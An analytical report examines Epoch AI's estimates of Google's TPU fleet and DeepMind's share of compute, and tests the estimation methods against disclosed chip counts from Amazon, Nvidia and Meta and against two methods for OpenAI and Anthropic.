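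If Google had also needed only five weeks, about 89% of its fleet would have been running and DeepMind would have had 2.0 million H100e. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told a conference that the company tries to match deliveries to construction so that chips don't sit in a warehouse for months (Alphabet, 2026). She was describing a goal, though, and mentioned construction delays in the same talk. An industry analyst quoted by Epoch says Google buys Nvidia chips because it doesn't have enough TPUs to fill its data centres. If so, new TPUs should go into service quickly. The growth in Google's electricity use in 2025 weakly suggests a longer wait.

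Using a single typical lag for every chip also gives too low a figure when delays vary. Epoch gives the extreme example of a company that installs a third of its chips immediately and stores the rest for a year. If its fleet grew 3.7-fold over the year, as Google's did in 2025, 52% of its chips would be running. Applying a one-year lag to all of them would give 27%. Real delays vary less, but any variation of this kind biases the figure in the same direction.

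Most of the chips not yet running are the newest ones. If chips start running one quarter after delivery, only about 51,000 of the roughly 133,000 Ironwoods that Google had received by the end of 2025 would have been running by then. The running TPUs would also have been less efficient than the whole fleet, at about 930 H100e per megawatt compared with 1,009.

### The half that goes to Google Cloud

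Epoch splits the running fleet between Google Cloud and Google's internal uses, then estimates DeepMind's share of each:

DeepMind's share = Cloud share × DeepMind's share of Cloud + internal share × DeepMind's share of internal use

With Epoch's medians, this is 0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%. Cloud's share includes DeepMind compute because Epoch counts running Gemini models for business customers as DeepMind's, along with research and training.

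Of these inputs, only the 50% comes from the company. In March 2026, Ashkenazi said that "approximately half or just over half of our ML [machine learning] compute this year" would go to Cloud. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a press article about her remarks at a Morgan Stanley conference "this spring". If the article refers to the March 2026 conference, it has the wrong year. If it refers to the 2025 conference, the figure was a plan made early in the year rather than a report of what happened.

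It is also unclear what she was measuring. She made the March 2026 remark while discussing investment, so she may have meant half of the new capacity rather than half of everything installed. If she meant half of the spending, Cloud probably has less than half of the H100e. Nvidia chips cost more than TPUs for the same computing power, and Cloud probably has most of them because Google mostly uses TPUs for its own work.

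These doubts make little difference to the DeepMind estimate. The table varies one input at a time across its 90% interval.

| Input | Range | DeepMind's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud's share of Google's compute | 45–55% | 1.61–1.54 million H100e |
| DeepMind's share of Cloud | 20–61% | 1.32–2.02 million |
| DeepMind's share of internal use | 40–81% | 1.28–1.98 million |

The two inputs that matter are both guesses, as Epoch acknowledges. For Cloud, Epoch ranks Google third in the business market, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, as does the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Epoch reasons that Anthropic probably used less than a million H100e to serve all its customers, so Gemini's business customers probably needed less than that. This upper limit is loose, because a million H100e would be 58% of Cloud's half.

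Google's token counts suggest a figure below 35%. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said that customers' direct use of its models through the API, the interface for software developers, had passed 10 billion tokens a minute. Processing that many tokens would take 18,000 to 90,000 Ironwood chips, or about 40,000 to 210,000 H100e, at the speeds SemiAnalysis measured with a large open model. Epoch's median estimate for Gemini within Cloud is about 600,000 H100e. Several factors could explain the gap. Gemini may be harder to run than the test model, Google needs spare capacity for busy hours, and API use leaves out some business products. Even so, 35% looks more likely to be too high than too low.

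### DeepMind's share of internal computing

Alphabet's accounts give some indirect evidence on research through an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.76 billion in 2025. Alphabet says this is mainly shared AI research and development, though it also covers philanthropy and some legal and administrative costs. Epoch estimates that the AI part was running at $15 to 20 billion a year by the end of 2025.

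OpenAI spent about $8 billion of its $19 billion research budget on computing, or 42%. The same proportion at Google would be $6.3 billion to $8.4 billion. At $1 per H100e-hour, a little above Epoch's estimate of Google's cost, that pays for 720,000 to 960,000 H100e for a year. Epoch thinks DeepMind used roughly a million H100e for research, but it calls the evidence weak and doesn't put the spending figures directly into the model.

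If research alone used a million H100e, it would exceed the model's median estimate for all of DeepMind, which is 970,000 H100e, or 57% of internal computing. That would leave nothing for the consumer products DeepMind's share also has to cover, including the Gemini app, with its 750 million monthly users, and the AI answers in Google Search. If the spending estimate is right, DeepMind's share of internal computing must be well above 57%.

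SemiAnalysis's estimate is higher still. It puts DeepMind's training at about 40% of all Google's compute, which would be 1.37 million H100e of the running fleet. DeepMind's training isn't part of Cloud's half, so it would use 80% of the internal half. Only 340,000 H100e would remain for consumer Gemini, advertising, YouTube, the self-driving company Waymo and everything else.

That seems too little. Epoch estimates that Meta used about 830,000 H100e for its core business, mostly to recommend posts and advertisements, and Google's advertising revenue is similar to Meta's. Epoch's median leaves Google 740,000 H100e for such uses, which is much closer to Meta's figure. Perhaps SemiAnalysis was counting only TPUs. If so, 40% of the TPUs running would be about a million H100e, in line with the estimate from research spending, but this is speculation.

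Part of the disagreement may come from how people define DeepMind's compute. For example, Google uses Gemini models to match advertisements to searches. Epoch counts the use of DeepMind models but tries to leave out the advertising business, and this use falls under both.

Estimates of DeepMind's growth are even weaker. Epoch estimates that DeepMind had 420,000 H100e at the end of 2024, with an interval of 214,000 to 775,000. That figure is based on a 44% share, which Epoch calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". DeepMind's estimated increase of nearly fourfold in 2025 therefore mostly reflects the 3.7-fold growth of Google's whole fleet.

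### TPUs that Google doesn't own

Until the end of 2025, a forecaster could assume that Google owned every TPU. Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud provider's, so Google's 3.73 million H100e included the TPUs that Anthropic used through Google Cloud. Epoch's estimate of what Anthropic uses also includes those TPUs, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

In 2026 TPUs began to reach other owners in two ways. One was that Broadcom started to supply Anthropic directly, with orders worth $21 billion. Epoch AI assumes few or no deliveries before January 2026 and estimates that the gigawatt planned for the year would take 10 to 20% of TPU production. At Ironwood's price of $12,000 per chip, $21 billion would buy 1.75 million chips, nearly three times as many as a gigawatt can run. The difference is probably in part because the orders are for complete racks, not just chips.

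Google also began selling complete TPU systems itself. It delivered the first ones to customers' data centres in the second quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*, and expected most of the revenue from its existing agreements in 2027. In *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, Haranas (2026) reports that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to Cloud's growth by the third quarter. Google was also making systems available through other providers, such as Oracle.

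Google's own sales are harder to trace than Broadcom's. When Google buys a chip and resells it, Broadcom counts the revenue as a sale to Google, so even a full list of Broadcom's customers wouldn't show who ends up with the chip. Google is also building up an inventory of systems to sell, so it temporarily owns some chips that DeepMind will never use.

Epoch credits every TPU to Google but says it will revisit this practice. It informally defines ownership as control of the computing power rather than legal title, and says the ownership of one data centre linked to Anthropic's order is complicated. Ownership will matter more for the 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs due to Anthropic from 2027. heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* equates this with 3.5 million chips at 1,000 watts each. If the power for hosts and networking is included, 3.5 gigawatts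 would supply about 2.1 million Ironwoods, or 4.9 million H100e, more than Google's entire TPU fleet at the end of 2025.

A forecaster could also subtract outside sales twice. Suppose 5 million H100e are running, including 1 million in systems that Google has sold. If Ashkenazi's "half" for Cloud includes those systems, 2.5 million are left for internal use. Subtracting the sold systems first and then halving the remaining 4 million would leave only 2 million.

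DeepMind may also use chips that Google doesn't own. Google planned to use more capacity from other companies starting in the third quarter of 2026. The 110,000 Nvidia chips it agreed to rent from SpaceX would add about 280,000 H100e.

### Retired chips

Epoch AI leaves retired chips in its totals because AI hardware lasts for several years and recent deliveries far outweigh old ones. This simplification is safe for computing power, but retirements affect the number of chips much more. If Google had scrapped every v5e by the end of 2025, its total TPU computing power would have fallen by about 13% and its number of TPUs by around 40%.

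Google has more reason to retire old chips early when it is short of power than when it is short of chips. Its v5e chips account for about 920 megawatts of IT power and provide 468,000 H100e, while the same power could run Ironwood chips providing 1.3 million H100e. When chips are scarce, old ones are worth keeping, which is why Epoch assumes that CoreWeave will retire none in 2026.

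## How the estimates fared when companies published real numbers

By early December 2026, neither Google nor Broadcom had published a count of TPUs, and no leaked count had surfaced. The closest substitute is a remark by Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, at a Goldman Sachs conference in September. He said Google's TPU business was more than twice the size of the next-largest cloud company's, according to 정 (2026), in *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*. Epoch estimates that Google's TPUs had about four times the computing power of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Kurian's remark is consistent with that estimate, but it would also be consistent with a TPU fleet half as large, and he was probably comparing revenue rather than computing power.

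Other companies offer a better test of the methods. Amazon and Nvidia have disclosed chip totals, Meta once forecast its own computing power, and a forecaster can compare two methods for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Amazon: 2.5 million chips estimated, 1.4 million disclosed

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. On 5 February 2026, Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed". On the earnings call, the company said "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*.

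"Landed" could mean delivered or running, and the figure probably describes early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI still considers 1.4 million the best estimate for the end of the year, give or take perhaps 10%. Even the top of that margin, 1.54 million, is well below the bottom of the original range.

The original estimate started from the two large data-centre campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic under Project Rainier:

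total chips = chips at the two campuses ÷ the campuses' share of all Trainium2 chips

Dividing the 1.3 million chips at the campuses by their share of the total, 52%, gives 2.5 million. Both inputs now look wrong. The campus count included a million chips in Indiana, the number Amazon had said it would reach by the end of the year. The estimate included them without confirmation that they were running, on the reasoning that Amazon had very likely bought them. Epoch has since lowered the Indiana figure to about 714,000, which brings the two campuses to 1.03 million.

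If that is right, the campuses held 74% of Amazon's 1.4 million chips. Correcting only the campus count would have lowered the estimate to 2.0 million, and correcting only the share would have lowered it to 1.8 million, so the share was the larger error. The share was also close to a guess, and some evidence already suggested that it should be higher. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 had grown by 150% in one quarter as the campuses came online. If all of that growth came from the campuses, they supplied at least 60% of the quarter's revenue.

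The inflated campus count caused a further mistake. Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be made in 2025. You and colleagues called this an apparent underestimate, since the two campuses alone seemed to hold 1.3 million. Epoch now thinks Amazon received about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, after 300,000 in 2024. Morgan Stanley's forecast was about right, and the satellite images and company plans behind the campus count were misleading.

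Epoch later rebuilt the data-centre model with wider ranges. The new median estimate is 1.9 million chips, still 36% too high, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The interval contains the true figure, but Epoch already knew that figure when it chose the ranges, so this is weak evidence that the method works.

The campus counts may also be too high. Epoch estimates that the two campuses held 750,000 chips by mid-2025. By Epoch's own timeline, Amazon had received only that many Trainium2 chips by then, which leaves none for its other data centres or waiting to be installed.

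The original error was about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly a fifth of Google's estimated TPU fleet. The number of Amazon's older chips remains even less certain. Epoch estimates that Amazon deployed between 200,000 and 1 million Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024, with the low and high figures coming from different research firms.

### Nvidia: the right count from the wrong price

Nvidia is a better guide to how accurate the TPU estimates are, because Epoch estimates Nvidia's chip numbers in much the same way, by dividing revenue by price. Jensen Huang disclosed that through October 2025, Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and, in the usual way of counting, 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, which is 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is 15% too low.

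The model's errors mostly cancel in the total chip count, which is 6.84 million against a disclosed 7 million. They cancel less well in computing power, because each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e. The model's chips add up to 10.7 million H100e, 7% below the 11.6 million for the disclosed chips.

#### Why the Hopper count came out close

Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch's model assigns about $126 billion to Hopper, at an average price of about $29,000. Both figures are higher than Huang's, so the differences mostly cancel when revenue is divided by price. If Epoch had used Huang's price with its own revenue figure, it would have counted 5 million Hoppers, 26% too many.

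Some of the extra $26 billion may come from rounding in Huang's $100 billion figure. Epoch also suggests that the model's Hopper revenue includes money Nvidia earned from other things, such as server parts, software and the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip that the model leaves out. The L40 can't explain much of the difference, since one analyst expected it to bring in only $2 to $3 billion in 2023.

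Nvidia's disclosed total doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's Hopper estimate either, because Epoch used the total to adjust the estimate. In January 2026 Epoch found a bug that had made its model use higher prices than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count further above Nvidia's total, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had started.

#### Why there are too few Blackwells

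The Blackwell gap is the fairer test because Epoch left it unresolved. Huang's figure was 6 million pieces of silicon, while Epoch's 2.54 million chips contain only about 5 million. Rounding is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the head of a listed company would be more likely to round sales down than up.

One possible cause is that the model attributes to Hopper revenue that came from Blackwell. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers account for about $9 billion. At the model's average Blackwell price of about $39,000, that money would buy 220,000 chips, roughly half of the 460,000 missing.

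Price could explain the rest of the gap, since the count would reach 3 million if the average Blackwell sold for $36,000. Epoch prices every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, but the standalone versions cost slightly less and the weaker B100 less still, so an 8% overestimate of the average price is plausible. An error of that size would be hard to detect without Huang's total, and there is no such total for TPUs.

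### Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta's forecast of its fleet size provides a rough test of how well Epoch AI divides a supplier's sales among customers. That division is a large part of the TPU estimate, and the Nvidia comparison doesn't test it. Epoch estimates that Meta owned 829,000 H100e at the end of 2024, with a 90% interval of 658,000 to 1.05 million. Meta had forecast 600,000 for that date.

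Epoch points out that 600,000 nearly matches its estimate of 603,000 for Meta's Nvidia chips alone. If Meta's forecast left out the chips it buys from AMD, Epoch's estimate was almost exactly right. If the forecast covered all its AI chips, Epoch's estimate was 38% too high and its interval did not include 600,000. Meta may also have bought more chips than it planned.

#### Power against spending

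No chip count exists for OpenAI, but Epoch has estimated its computing power in two ways. The power model converts the capacity OpenAI disclosed, 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, into computing power using the mix of chips Nvidia sold. The spending model divides OpenAI's reported cloud bills, $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025, by the hourly price of renting an H100e.

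| Date | Power model | 90% interval | Spending model | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 H100e | 276,000–485,000 | 506,000 H100e | 297,000–773,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.64 million H100e | 1.14–2.41 million |

The two models agree within 6% for 2025 but differ by 32% for 2024, when the spending model's median lies just outside the power model's interval. The power figure is probably closer for 2024. The spending model has to convert a full-year bill into a rate of spending on 31 December, and the result depends on how spending grew. Smooth growth between the two annual totals would put the rate at about $10 billion a year. A rate of $7.7 billion would lower the spending model's estimate to 384,000 H100e. That would mean most of the growth came later in 2025, which is plausible because OpenAI's power more than tripled during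 the year while its annual bill grew 2.4-fold.

One model uses megawatts and the other uses dollars, so an error in watts per chip doesn't affect the spending model. But the two aren't fully independent, because an expectation about the answer influenced the power model. Epoch reads OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because reading them as facility power would give only just over a million H100e. The spending estimate is good evidence for the IT reading, but a forecaster who uses it to choose that reading can't count the resulting agreement as a second confirmation.

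The estimates may also be less accurate for other companies than for OpenAI. For Anthropic at the end of 2025, the power figure from OpenAI's memo gives 1.19 million H100e, while scaling by Anthropic's cloud spending gives only about 690,000.

### The errors as ratios

In this table, a ratio above 1 means the estimate was higher than the comparison figure. Only the first three rows compare an estimate with a disclosed count. For the Nvidia rows, the last column uses the typical interval in Epoch's database, a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

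| Estimate | Result | Compared with | Ratio | Within the estimate's range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Trainium2, end of 2025 | 2.5 million chips | 1.4 million, disclosed | 1.79 | No |
| Nvidia's Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million chips | 4 million, disclosed | 1.08 | Yes |
| Nvidia's Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million chips | 3 million, disclosed | 0.85 | Yes |
| Meta's AI chips, end of 2024 | 829,000 H100e | 600,000, Meta's forecast | 1.38 | No |
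| OpenAI from spending, end of 2024 | 506,000 H100e | 384,000, from power | 1.32 | Yes |
| OpenAI from spending, end of 2025 | 1.64 million H100e | 1.74 million, from power | 0.94 | Yes |
| Anthropic from spending, end of 2025 | 690,000 H100e | 1.19 million, from power | 0.58 | No range given |

Epoch's 90% interval for Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025 is 3.07 to 4.55 million H100e, a factor of 1.22 either side of the median of 3.73 million. An interval that narrow would have contained the published number in three of the seven comparisons, and one with a factor of 1.4 would have contained it in five. The comparisons are few and weren't chosen at random, so they can't settle how wide an interval should be, but they give some reason to think this one is too narrow.

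### What error to expect for TPUs

Like the Nvidia estimate, the TPU estimate divides a supplier's reported revenue by a price, whereas the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 scaled up from two sites using a guessed share. The TPU model also needs a share, Google's part of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue, but an error in it can distort the estimate less. Epoch assumes about 90% for 2025, so if the true share were 100%, the estimate would be only 10% too low. The 52% share assumed for Amazon leaves room for an error of almost a factor of two.

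Even so, the TPU model should do worse than the Nvidia model, because Epoch knows less about every input. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware separately from networking, and its executives tell investors roughly how much comes from each generation. Analysts and buyers report what its chips cost. For TPUs, Epoch has to estimate the revenue, each generation's share of it, and the cost of the chips.

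One can build a rough error for the TPU fleet from three parts:

- **Price.** The Blackwell count was off by a factor of 1.18, even though Blackwell prices are better known than TPU prices.
- **Revenue.** The lower reading of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue would put Google's spending in fiscal 2025 at $10 to 11 billion instead of $12 billion, a factor of about 1.14.
- **Production mix.** The January 2026 revision of the TPU model raised its total computing power by 36%, mostly by changing the mix. The error that remains could be as large, or perhaps half as large.

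Unrelated errors partly cancel, so the combined error factor is smaller than the product of the three. It is about 1.45 if the remaining error in the mix is as large as the January revision, and about 1.3 if it is half as large. The physical chip count should be more accurate, perhaps to within a factor of 1.25, because the mix affects it much less.

A factor of 1.4 is a reasonable choice for the fleet's computing power. It gives a range of 2.7 to 5.2 million H100e, nearly twice as wide as the published one. A much higher upper bound would be hard to defend, since the growth in Google's electricity use rules out a fleet above roughly 5.7 million.

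The true figure may be more likely to be above the median than below it. The Nvidia model undercounted the newest chips, and the January revision corrected the same error in the TPU model. But two cases are weak evidence, and other evidence suggests a lower figure. For example, Google may have kept buying v5p chips through 2025.

Estimates for single quarters of 2026 are less reliable than the 2025 total. Broadcom now has more custom-chip customers, so TPUs' share of its revenue is harder to estimate. If Hock Tan's price per gigawatt applies to chips already delivered, it implies that the third-quarter count is too high by more than Epoch's typical factor of 1.5.
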